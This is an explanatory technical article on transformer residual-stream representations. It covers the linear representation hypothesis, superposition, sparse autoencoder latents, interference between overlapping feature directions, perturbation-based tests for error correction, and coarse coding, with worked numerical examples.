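# Large overlapping features and crisp single-concept features in transformer residual streams

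## Directions, features and the question at issue

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, by doing arithmetic on lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from those lists and that arithmetic. Much of the field assumes that each list is a sum of directions and that each direction stands for one concept, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. A growing number of results suggest that many concepts instead occupy larger structures, which overlap with one another or need several dimensions. A researcher who finds a direction that predicts deception may therefore have found the variable the model itself uses for deception, or only part of a larger structure.

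### Activations and readings

An *activation* is the list of d numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token. It is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. Most language models are transformers, which stack two kinds of component: attention modules, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how each component takes in the current vector, computes an update and adds it back. After any layer, the vector equals the token's starting vector plus all the updates so far. This running total is the *residual stream*. Nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual entries, so researchers have no particular reason to expect any one entry to have a meaning, and they look for meaning in directions instead.

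A *direction* is a vector of length one. The reading of an activation along a direction is their *dot product*, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the features "cat" and "happy" as an example. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8). A text with two units of cat and one of happy then gives the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The reading along the cat direction is 2.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.6, and along the happy direction it is 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2. Both readings are too high because the angle between the directions is less than 90 degrees, so each reading includes some of the other feature. The excess (0.6 for cat, 1.2 for happy) is called *interference*.

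*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). The cat and happy directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Doubling an activation doubles its dot product with each direction but does not change the cosine similarities.

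### Concepts, features and the tools for finding them

A *concept* is a property that a human names, such as "is about Wednesday" or "is false". A *feature* is a variable that the model represents and uses, whether or not anyone has a word for it. A model's features can differ from human concepts, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at identifying whether each square held a black or a white piece. Accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99 per cent when researchers instead tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the model apparently represented pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than as black and white.

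Other authors use the word "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues use it for a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects it. Garg and colleagues mean any function of the input text, which can exist without a model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) applies the word to a unit of an interpretability tool. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

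A *linear probe* is a classifier or regression trained on labeled activations. Training picks weights w and an offset b so that w · h + b predicts the concept from the activation h. High accuracy shows that the concept can be decoded from the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that it doesn't show whether any later layer uses that information.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation by adding up dictionary vectors, each multiplied by its number in the list. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

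A *latent* is one entry in an SAE's dictionary. It is part of the tool and may or may not match a feature of the model. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found latents that seemed to have a single clear meaning but failed to activate on some inputs where they should have, because more specific latents had absorbed those cases.

*Steering* means adding some amount of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to change what it does. In the best-known case, researchers increased the activation of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge. Such an effect is evidence that later layers respond to the direction, which probe accuracy cannot show.

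### The claims inside the linear representation hypothesis

The idea that models represent concepts as directions goes back to word vectors, where adding a fixed male-to-female offset to the vector for "king" gave roughly the vector for "queen". It is now called the *linear representation hypothesis*, a name that spread after a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

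Those papers make claims of different strengths. In the strong version, every feature is a direction, so a single good counterexample refutes it. In the weak version, only some features are directions. Lee and colleagues complain that no result can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of those features. They propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a specified model, layer and dataset. They also ask authors to say whether they mean that the representation forms or that the model uses it.

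*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects. Three of these matter most here, and the literature has several names for each.

| Claim | In symbols | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: a linear function recovers the concept | w · h + b ≈ value of the concept | "measurement" in Lee and colleagues, "decoding" in Yao and colleagues, "linear accessibility" in Garg and colleagues |
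| Displacement: changing the concept moves activations along a fixed direction | h(after) − h(before) ≈ v | "subspace" in Lee and colleagues, "displacement" in Yao and colleagues |
| Sum: the whole activation is a total of feature directions | h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … | "superposition" in Yao and colleagues, "linear representation" in Garg and colleagues |

A probe's weights and a displacement are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as a list of d numbers. Yao and colleagues distinguish them by how each changes when the coordinates change. In the cat-and-happy example, a probe with weights (1, −0.75) removes the interference. On the activation (2.6, 0.8), it gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the true amount of cat. Doubling the first entry of every activation, which only changes the units, stretches the displacement for happy from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 0.8). The probe's first weight must shrink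 from 1 to 0.5 for the probe to still give 2. The cosine between the cat and happy directions rises from 0.6 to about 0.83, although the text and the probe's answer stay the same. The cosine between two concepts therefore depends partly on the chosen geometry.

A successful probe does not show that the concept is one of the parts that make up the activation. Olah (2023) gives a simple counterexample in *Distributed Representations*: a network with one neuron for every pair of colour and shape. A red circle gives the activation (1, 0, 0, 0), a red square (0, 1, 0, 0), a blue circle (0, 0, 1, 0) and a blue square (0, 0, 0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) detects red without error. Yet it seems wrong to Olah to say that this network has a "red" feature, and the arithmetic supports his view.

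Turning the blue circle red moves the activation by (1, 0, −1, 0), and turning the blue square red moves it by (0, 1, 0, −1). These displacements are at right angles, so no fixed direction corresponds to "becoming red".

The sum claim also fails for the list red, blue, circle, square. If every object's activation were a colour direction plus a shape direction, the activations for the red circle and the blue square would have the same total as those for the red square and the blue circle, since both pairs contain the same four parts. The totals are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). These activations are still sums of directions if the list has one direction for each colour-shape pair, so the probe's success does not establish which list is right. This code is invented and is not evidence about what language models do, but it shows that being able to read features from activations does not imply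 that the activations are sums of those features' directions.

The reverse inference is also unsafe. Garg and colleagues prove that when several features are active at once, recovering them all with linear probes may require a layer with considerably more dimensions than recovering them with a non-linear method.

### Two pictures of the same activations

The crisp picture adds to the sum claim the condition that each feature has one direction and one meaning, and is active only when that meaning is present. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives a standard formulation, in which the activation is a bias plus a sum of concept directions with non-negative weights, and there are vastly more concepts than dimensions. This view makes the model tractable, because researchers can study features one by one instead of in every combination. It also has empirical support. Barez and colleagues note that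 many SAE latents are substantially more *monosemantic* (responsive to a single concept) than individual neurons, which are often *polysemantic* (responsive to several unrelated concepts). Some of those latents influence behaviour when researchers manipulate them.

If features are instead large and overlapping, probing and steering along directions still work, but a single narrow direction is the wrong unit of analysis for many concepts. The direction that a probe finds for "Wednesday" may be a line through a circle on which all seven days lie. A direction for "Christmas" may point where it does because of how Christmas relates to December and winter, which someone who studies that direction alone would miss. Other directions may carry information relevant to nearly every token, so a search for a single topic that activates them will fail.

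Both descriptions could be true of the same model, which might represent the Golden Gate Bridge with a single-concept feature and the weekdays as points on a circle. The open question is how much of a model each description covers, and for which concepts.

### Three senses of "large"

The word "large" covers three properties in this debate, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A feature can be *broad*, meaning that it is active on a wide range of inputs or over long stretches of text. For example, a feature for French would be active on every word of *Le Monde*, whereas a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would be inactive on almost all text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, mainly in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Some of these latents track how far the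 current token is from the start of its sentence. It makes sense for a model to represent this distance at every token, since predicting the next full stop depends on it.

Concepts can also have *shared directions*, which overlap in a way that reflects how the concepts are related. For example, December and Christmas appear in the same passages, so a system with limited space could save some by letting their directions overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, observed this in small autoencoders trained to compress and rebuild records of which words occur in Wikipedia passages. In these networks, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

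Finally, a feature can be *multidimensional*, meaning that it needs two or more dimensions and does not split into independent one-dimensional parts. For example, locating the tip of a clock's hour hand takes two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical, because the horizontal number is the same at two o'clock and four o'clock. The numbers also constrain each other, since the tip must be level with the centre when the hand points furthest right. A square on a chessboard also takes two numbers, but any column can go with any row, so the position splits into two separate features. Lee and colleagues' examples of multidimensional features include days of the week and months of the year, which lie on circles in the middle layers of the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

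A feature can be large in only one of these senses. Position in a sentence is broad, but a single direction can represent it. Sun and colleagues found that most of the latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens come in nearly opposite pairs. A latent cannot take negative values, so an SAE uses such a pair to cover both halves of a single line. "Christmas" is rare and has its own direction in the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, so it is large only in its overlap with other words. The weekday feature needs a plane, but it is active only when a text concerns days, and its plane could be at right angles to everything else in the model.

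The weekdays also fit more than one of these senses. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.62. The days can be described as separate features that share directions or as one multidimensional feature, "day of the week". In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah suggests looking at what lies between the points. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single continuous feature.

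Researchers also disagree on whether such a circle counts against the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list it as a counterexample to the strong version. Olah thinks the 2022 definition conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, and he considers the second much deeper. In his sense, a feature behaves linearly if adding it to others composes them and scaling it changes its intensity. A circle can behave linearly in this sense, and each point on it then defines a ray with a fixed meaning. A probe for "Wednesday" will therefore find a direction whether or not the model has a separate Wednesday feature.

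Both pictures allow for *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In the crisp picture, directions overlap only because space is limited. They stay as close to right angles as they can, and the network filters out the remaining interference. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, the overlaps reflect which words occur together, and the interference can help. Two concept directions will often have a nonzero cosine in either picture, so overlap alone is not enough to tell which is right. A pattern of overlaps that matches the relations between the concepts is stronger evidence against the crisp picture. Even then, a defender of that picture could fairly point out that each word in those toy networks still has its own single direction.

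## How crisp features can overlap

A residual stream with 4,096 entries can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. If each concept has its own direction, some directions must overlap, so the crisp-feature account is credible only if later layers can recover individual features despite the interference. Theory and experiments on small networks show that this is possible when few features are active at once, but the evidence that language models do it is less direct.

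### Three features in a plane

Two dimensions can hold three features as long as only one is active at a time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which three directions in a plane point 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, when they should be 1, 0 and 0. A network can correct this error exactly, at any strength, with a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero.

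With two features active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right two features but at half their actual strength. If their strengths are instead 1 and 0.4, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the ReLU removes the second feature entirely. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method of reading it can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

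The errors with two active features can be corrected, because the activation still holds the missing information. Subtracting the lowest reading from all three and dividing by 1.5 turns 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7 into 1, 0.4 and 0, the true strengths. This works whenever at least one feature is inactive, but it requires comparing the readings, which a ReLU applied to each one separately does not do. The number of features a layer can hold therefore depends on how later layers read it.

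### Interference in thousands of dimensions

Random directions overlap much less in a space with many dimensions. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of d small terms with random signs. These terms mostly cancel, so the typical cosine is about 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the two directions within one degree of perpendicular.

If k features are active at strength 1 in d dimensions, each one randomly adds or subtracts about 1/√d from any other feature's reading. The typical size of a sum of random signs grows with the square root of the number of terms, so the total interference is about √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this estimate. With 64 active features and 4,096 dimensions, the interference is about 8/64 = 0.125, so an active feature reads about 1 and an inactive one about 0, each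 give or take 0.125.

A layer may hold so many features that even this margin allows frequent errors. A threshold of 0.5 lies four standard deviations above zero, so a normally distributed reading for an inactive feature exceeds it about three times in 100,000. With a million inactive features, that gives roughly 32 false alarms per token. Raising the threshold to 0.65 reduces them to about one every ten tokens, but an active feature is then missed about once every six tokens. A million crisp features could thus share 4,096 dimensions with few errors if the directions and the sets of active features are random and the threshold is well placed.

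Computing something new from the stored features takes more dimensions than reading them. Li and colleagues studied a layer that must determine, for every pair of features, whether both are active. For a million features with 64 active, their leading-order formula gives about 12,000 dimensions, compared with about 4,200 for reading each feature. They also found that errors cluster, because one inactive feature with a falsely high reading can produce a wrong answer for every pair that joins it to an active feature. The average number of errors can therefore be large even when most inputs produce none.

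### How many features linear probes can recover

These estimates describe typical inputs, whereas Garg and colleagues asked for a guarantee on every input. They assume that the activation is exactly a sum of feature directions, that at most k of m features are active, and that each strength lies between −1 and 1. A fixed linear probe for each feature must recover its strength to within an error ε, whichever features are active. Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and that any arrangement of the directions requires at least a constant times (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions.

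The square of k comes from the worst case, in which all the overlaps have the same sign. For example, 64 overlaps of 1/64 would then add up to 1, as large as the reading of a real feature. Preventing this requires every overlap to be smaller than ε/k. Random directions achieve that for all pairs once d reaches about 4k² log m / ε². Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features m can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d.

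For a million features and an error of 0.5, this construction needs about 3,500 dimensions if four features are active at once, but about 900,000 if 64 are active, which is hardly better than one dimension per feature. Adding an offset and a threshold to each probe doesn't change how the requirement grows. Compressed sensing needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions for k active features out of m, but it solves an optimisation problem for every input. Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders partly because stronger methods might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

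Training reduces a language model's average error, which doesn't require the model to handle every possible combination of features accurately. The estimate for typical inputs is therefore probably the better guide to its capacity, but only if the features that occur together in real text behave like a random selection.

Garg and colleagues also show that crisp features need not be nearly perpendicular to one another. In their construction, every feature direction includes the same large extra vector, so all the directions nearly coincide. The probes still work because each is nearly perpendicular to that shared vector. What matters is the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction. (If all these vectors must have a length close to one, the probes and directions line up and different features must be nearly perpendicular after all.)

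A vector shared by all the embeddings complicates the use of cosines as evidence, because it can raise every cosine without making the tokens hard to separate. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the cosine similarities between token embeddings, the vectors with which the residual stream starts, in dozens of open models. In one group of models the similarities clustered tightly around zero, while in another the average ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9 across models. Guha concludes that the second group does not use superposition in its embeddings. That doesn't follow, since a shared vector could account for the high cosines. Guha acknowledges that extending either result from tokens to features is a hypothesis.

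### Superposition in trained toy networks

Training may not find a good arrangement even if one exists. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does, using networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input was a list of features, and each feature was zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then rebuilt it approximately as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of offsets. Training minimised the sum, over inputs and features, of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance assigned to feature i.

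Without the ReLU, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions, starting with the most important. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were often active. As features became active less often, it stored more of them in overlapping directions.

Elhage and colleagues explain the change by grouping the loss according to how many features are active. When features are rare, nearly all inputs have at most one active feature. On those inputs, negative interference adds no loss because the ReLU removes it, and a negative offset can also remove small positive interference. The remaining tradeoff is between the benefit of storing an extra feature and the errors on the few inputs where several features are active.

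The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 (active) with probability p and 0 otherwise. A network that stores one feature and ignores the other has an average squared error of p. A network that stores them in opposite directions misses both when both are active and makes no other errors, so its average squared error is 2p². At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, storing both is better when p is below min(1, I)/(1 + I). This threshold is 0.5 when I = 1 and about 0.09 when I = 0.1.

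At that boundary, the best solution jumps from ignoring a feature to giving it a full-length direction opposite the other feature's. Elhage and colleagues saw such jumps, which they call a phase change, in trained networks. As they varied sparsity and importance, features switched sharply between being absent, sharing a dimension and having their own dimension.

A poor linear probe score does not establish that a crisp feature is absent. For the same two-feature network, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear prediction of either feature explains only half its variance, however sparse the features are. A prediction using a ReLU explains about 99 per cent at p = 0.01.

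In larger toy networks, the directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension by dividing its squared length by the sum of the squared projections of all features onto its direction. For the three features at 120 degrees, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at values such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this regularity was partly specific to their toy model.

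Their more important result is that superposition can arise from ordinary training, in a case where the true features are known because the researchers chose them. But in the main experiments every feature was a single number, independent of the others, so nothing in the data favored any other kind of structure.

### Looking for crisp features in language models

The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody has a list of their true features. Early work looked at individual neurons, the units inside a multilayer perceptron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only a few neurons, sometimes just one. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one context, such as the language of the text. Neurons in early layers were more often polysemantic, and probes had to combine several of them to detect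 a concept.

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that is either on or off in a setting with four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the less interpretable neuron, even though no directions overlap.

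Better evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which look for directions instead of neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained one with 4,096 latents on a layer of 512 neurons in their one-layer transformer. One member of the team then scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. He scored 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 latents and neurons, because a polysemantic unit can look monosemantic to someone who sees only its strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median range for a latent scored 12, and the team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable.

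Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which one latent is active. That share rises from 25 per cent where the latent is barely active to 98 per cent where it is strongly active. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from different random starting weights, had a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first latent.

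The match to Arabic is imperfect, however. The latent missed the common prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent was active instead. Its weak activations on other text might be interference, or they might mean that its direction is slightly wrong. Replacing the layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to prediction, so the autoencoder missed some of what the layer does.

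*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted millions of latents, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The latents far outnumber the model's dimensions, which Guha calls direct evidence of superposition. However, researchers choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, so the number of latents doesn't measure how many features the model has. Others have since questioned whether the dictionary is the correct one, but the result still shows that many specific concepts have usable directions in a large model.

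### A test based on perturbations

If a model computes with overlapping features, interference can build up from layer to layer unless something removes it. In one theoretical construction that Shi and colleagues review, a correction layer after each computing layer restores a cleaner version of the features. This correction must suppress small disturbances in general but preserve changes along feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this difference between feature directions and other directions.

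Their main experiment used Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each of 30 short web texts, they took the last token's activation at layer 2, rotated it towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and ran the rest of the model. They then measured how far the activation near the end of the model had moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, a known phenomenon called an *activation plateau*. Larger rotations produced a clear response. The angle at which this response crossed a set threshold was the measure of the model's robustness in that direction.

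The central comparison was between pure directions and mixtures of two. For each pair, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how far they had to push along each direction alone, then along blends of the two. They fitted the results to the curve

(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1,

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions in the blend when the response crosses the threshold, and x₀ and y₀ are the amounts needed when each is used alone. If p = 2, a blend works as well as a pure direction once each axis is scaled by its own sensitivity. If p is above 2, a blend needs a larger push. For an even blend the extra factor is 2 to the power (1/2 − 1/p), which is about 1.05 when p is 2.3.

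If the exponent were 2, the model could not make the kind of correction that superposition needs. Its response would follow a quadratic formula, which has at most as many independent sensitivities as the space has dimensions. A model equally sensitive to two perpendicular directions would then be equally sensitive to every direction that combines them, so it could not single out more feature directions than the space has dimensions.

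Three of the six types of direction were candidates for features. *Contrastive* directions are the average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". *MELBO* directions come from a search for the directions that change later activations most. The third type was the most active latents of a sparse autoencoder. The other three, used for comparison, were random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and average differences between unrelated prompts.

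| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences of unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

Differences between unrelated prompts are the most demanding comparison, because they lack a shared concept but otherwise resemble contrastive directions. The contrastive result also held in five other models, at other layers and with other measures of the response. Gradually rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones reduced the exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0.

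The effect is consistent but small: an even blend needs a push only about 5 per cent larger than a pure direction does. It may be small because the directions are imprecise. In a toy network built to correct errors, the true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, while directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave only 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models. The authors put little weight on the toy network's exact numbers because it is very different from a transformer.

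This is the most direct evidence so far that language models treat some concept directions specially, as the crisp picture predicts. It doesn't demonstrate superposition, because 33 contrastive directions could all be perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also excluded pairs with a cosine of 0.1 or more to avoid distorting the directions. This removed 210 of the 528 contrastive pairs, so the test provides little evidence about related concepts that overlap.

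A rival explanation is that normal activations lie on a curved surface and later layers push slightly disturbed activations back onto it. The authors accept that this explanation, which doesn't require crisp features, would broadly fit their observations. In preliminary work, they searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. So an exponent above 2 isn't enough to identify a feature, though it may be necessary.

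### Interference between weights

Overlapping directions also create connections that serve no function. In the three-feature example, suppose a network has to copy each feature to its own output. The effective weight from a feature to an output is the dot product of their directions, which is 1 for the matching output and −0.5 for the other two. With three dimensions, those unwanted weights could be zero. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls unwanted weights of this kind *interference weights*.

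Such weights may explain a pattern in Bricken and colleagues' two one-layer transformers, where each latent raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The Arabic latent strongly raised the scores of Arabic characters in both models, but its effects on most other tokens were weak and largely unrelated between the two. Olah and colleagues reproduced this in toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Useful weights were positive in two separately trained networks, while interference weights were independent between them, as expected if interference is a by-product of how the features happened to be packed.

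Researchers cannot always filter out interference weights by ignoring small weights, because useful and useless weights overlap in size for some latents. A more principled test is to remove one weight at a time and check whether the model's predictions get worse, but ten million features would make 100 trillion pairs to test. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by studying one input at a time, but to explain how the model works in general, they need some way to separate the two kinds of weight. Olah and colleagues present their note as preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence. They are also unsure whether safety research can ignore interference weights, which affect what the model computes and might contribute to adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause errors).

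### Predictions and assumptions of the crisp picture

If crisp features in superposition fully explain the overlaps, a model retrained from new starting weights should learn the same features, but most of the overlaps between them should change, because they don't reflect meaning. Readings should also become noisier when more features are active, though a suitable threshold should still separate active features from inactive ones. These predictions assume that features are one-dimensional, uncorrelated and sparse.

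Most of the models above assume that features are one-dimensional. This can cause problems when features lie on a circle, as the weekdays do. If the model represents Wednesday, the reading along the Wednesday direction is 1, but the readings for Tuesday and Thursday are both 0.62. A threshold at zero would leave all three days active. A higher threshold could pick out Wednesday, but it would discard the positions between days, which may be part of what the model represents.

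Interference cancels only under the assumption that features are uncorrelated. Suppose that related features tend to occur together and that each pair has a cosine of 0.2. If eight of them are active at strength 1, a ninth, inactive feature would have a reading of 1.6, while a feature active alone would have a reading of only 1. No fixed threshold on these readings can classify both features correctly.

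Sparsity matters most, because the trained toy networks, the estimates for typical inputs and the storage guarantees all depend on it. In 4,096 dimensions, 1,024 active features would produce interference of about 0.5, which is half the reading of a feature that is actually active. Narrow features such as the Golden Gate Bridge add little interference because they are almost always inactive, while features that are active on a large share of all text add to it on almost every token.

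## Features that respond to many inputs

Interference favors narrow features. But broad features can together specify something more precisely than an equal number of narrow ones, as researchers worked out long before transformers existed.

### Coarse coding

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, consider how a network should record the position of a point using units that are either on or off. Each unit has a circular zone and is on when the point lies inside it. If the zones are small and do not overlap, only one unit is on at a time, and the point could be anywhere in its zone. If the zones are large and overlap, many units are on, and the point must lie in the region that all their zones share. For a given number of units, this shared region is usually smaller than one of the small zones, so large zones usually record the position more precisely.

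To measure accuracy, Hinton and his co-authors counted how many different on-off patterns occur as the point moves along a straight line of fixed length. The pattern changes whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone, which happens twice for each zone on the line. A zone of radius r touches the line if its centre is within r of it. In a plane, the centres that qualify fill a strip of width 2r. In three dimensions they fill a cylinder with cross-section πr², and in k dimensions the cross-section is proportional to r^(k−1). With n centres scattered evenly through the space, the accuracy a therefore follows

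a ∝ n × r^(k−1).

For example, take a square with sides of length 1 and 1,000 zones of radius 0.05. A line across the square passes through about 100 zones, entering and leaving each, so the pattern changes about 200 times. Tripling the radius to 0.15 gives about 600 changes, so 333 of the larger zones would be enough to give about 200. The benefit grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In four dimensions, tripling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 3³ = 27, so the network can reach the same accuracy with 1/27 as many units. In one dimension, the exponent is zero and larger zones bring no benefit.

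The tradeoff is that more units are active at once. In the four-dimensional case, each zone covers 3⁴ = 81 times the volume, so each point activates 81/27 = 3 times as many units as before. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face the opposite constraint, because training penalises active latents while researchers can make the dictionary as large as their computing resources allow. An SAE might therefore represent a coarsely coded quantity with many narrow latents, so narrow latents are only weak evidence that the model's own features are narrow.

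Coarse coding is also bad at distinguishing nearby points. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* distinguishes accuracy (how far a point must move before the code changes) from resolution (how close two points can be and still be told apart). Two neighbouring points that are present together fall in mostly the same zones, so the pattern may not show where each one is, or even that there are two. The 1986 chapter's rule of thumb is that a zone should be about as wide as the gap between points present at the same time. If many points are present, the zones must be small and coarse coding loses its advantage. Neighbouring points also tend to have similar effects on later layers, because they activate similar sets of units. This helps when similar things call for similar responses, but interferes when they need different ones.

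The argument applies only partly to a residual stream. A reading along a direction is a continuous number, and with unlimited precision k such numbers would locate the point exactly. Coarse coding helps to the extent that noise or interference limits precision. Language also involves items that have no position in space. Hinton and colleagues extend the idea to these items by giving each unit a set of items instead of a zone. The active units then identify the item that all their sets share.

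### Composition and superposition

In a 2023 note on distributed representations, Olah argues that the term covers two different strategies. Suppose a network must represent 16 objects, one for each pairing of four colours with four shapes. With one neuron per object, it needs 16 neurons. The first strategy uses one neuron per colour and one per shape, so it needs only eight, and each neuron is on for a quarter of the objects. The second gives each object an arbitrary on-off pattern and needs only four neurons, because four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns.

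In the eight-neuron strategy, which Olah calls *composition*, a few broad properties jointly specify the object. The four-neuron strategy is an extreme form of superposition. Its neurons are even broader, since each is active for half of the objects, but no single neuron's activity has a meaning by itself. How often a unit is active is therefore weak evidence of whether it has a meaning.

Broad features and single-concept features share the same limited set of activation patterns. A set of m on-off neurons has 2^m patterns. Features that can occur in any combination need a separate pattern for every combination, so m neurons can hold only m of them. If only one feature occurs at a time, the same neurons can hold 2^m. Real features fall between these extremes. Many combinations never occur, which leaves unused patterns that a network can use to store other features in superposition. Broad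 features that combine freely use up these patterns.

Separate colour and shape neurons help the network generalise, because whatever it learns about green things applies immediately to new green objects. The network also loses some flexibility, because a linear read-out from these neurons cannot select black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. This is easy with one neuron per object.

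Composition makes features broad without making them vague. "Green" covers more objects than "green square" does, but it has a single meaning and would count as crisp. A zone in a coarse code can also be described exactly, for example as "within 0.15 of this centre", but that description is arbitrary and doesn't match a concept anyone would name. Researchers need to know what a model's features respond to in order to tell which kind of breadth it has.

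### How specific the latents are

A latent can be broader or narrower than its label. *Specificity*, or precision, is how often the concept is present when the latent is active, and it is low when the latent is too broad. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is how often the latent is active when the concept is present, and it is low when the latent is too narrow.

For concepts that a simple rule can recognise, Bricken and colleagues measured the correlation between the latent and the rule. It was 0.74 for their Arabic latent and 0.8 for their DNA latent. In all but two of the DNA disagreements they displayed, the latent was right, and the rule had failed for reasons such as spaces between groups of letters in the sequence. A mediocre correlation can therefore result from a poor definition of the concept rather than a poor latent.

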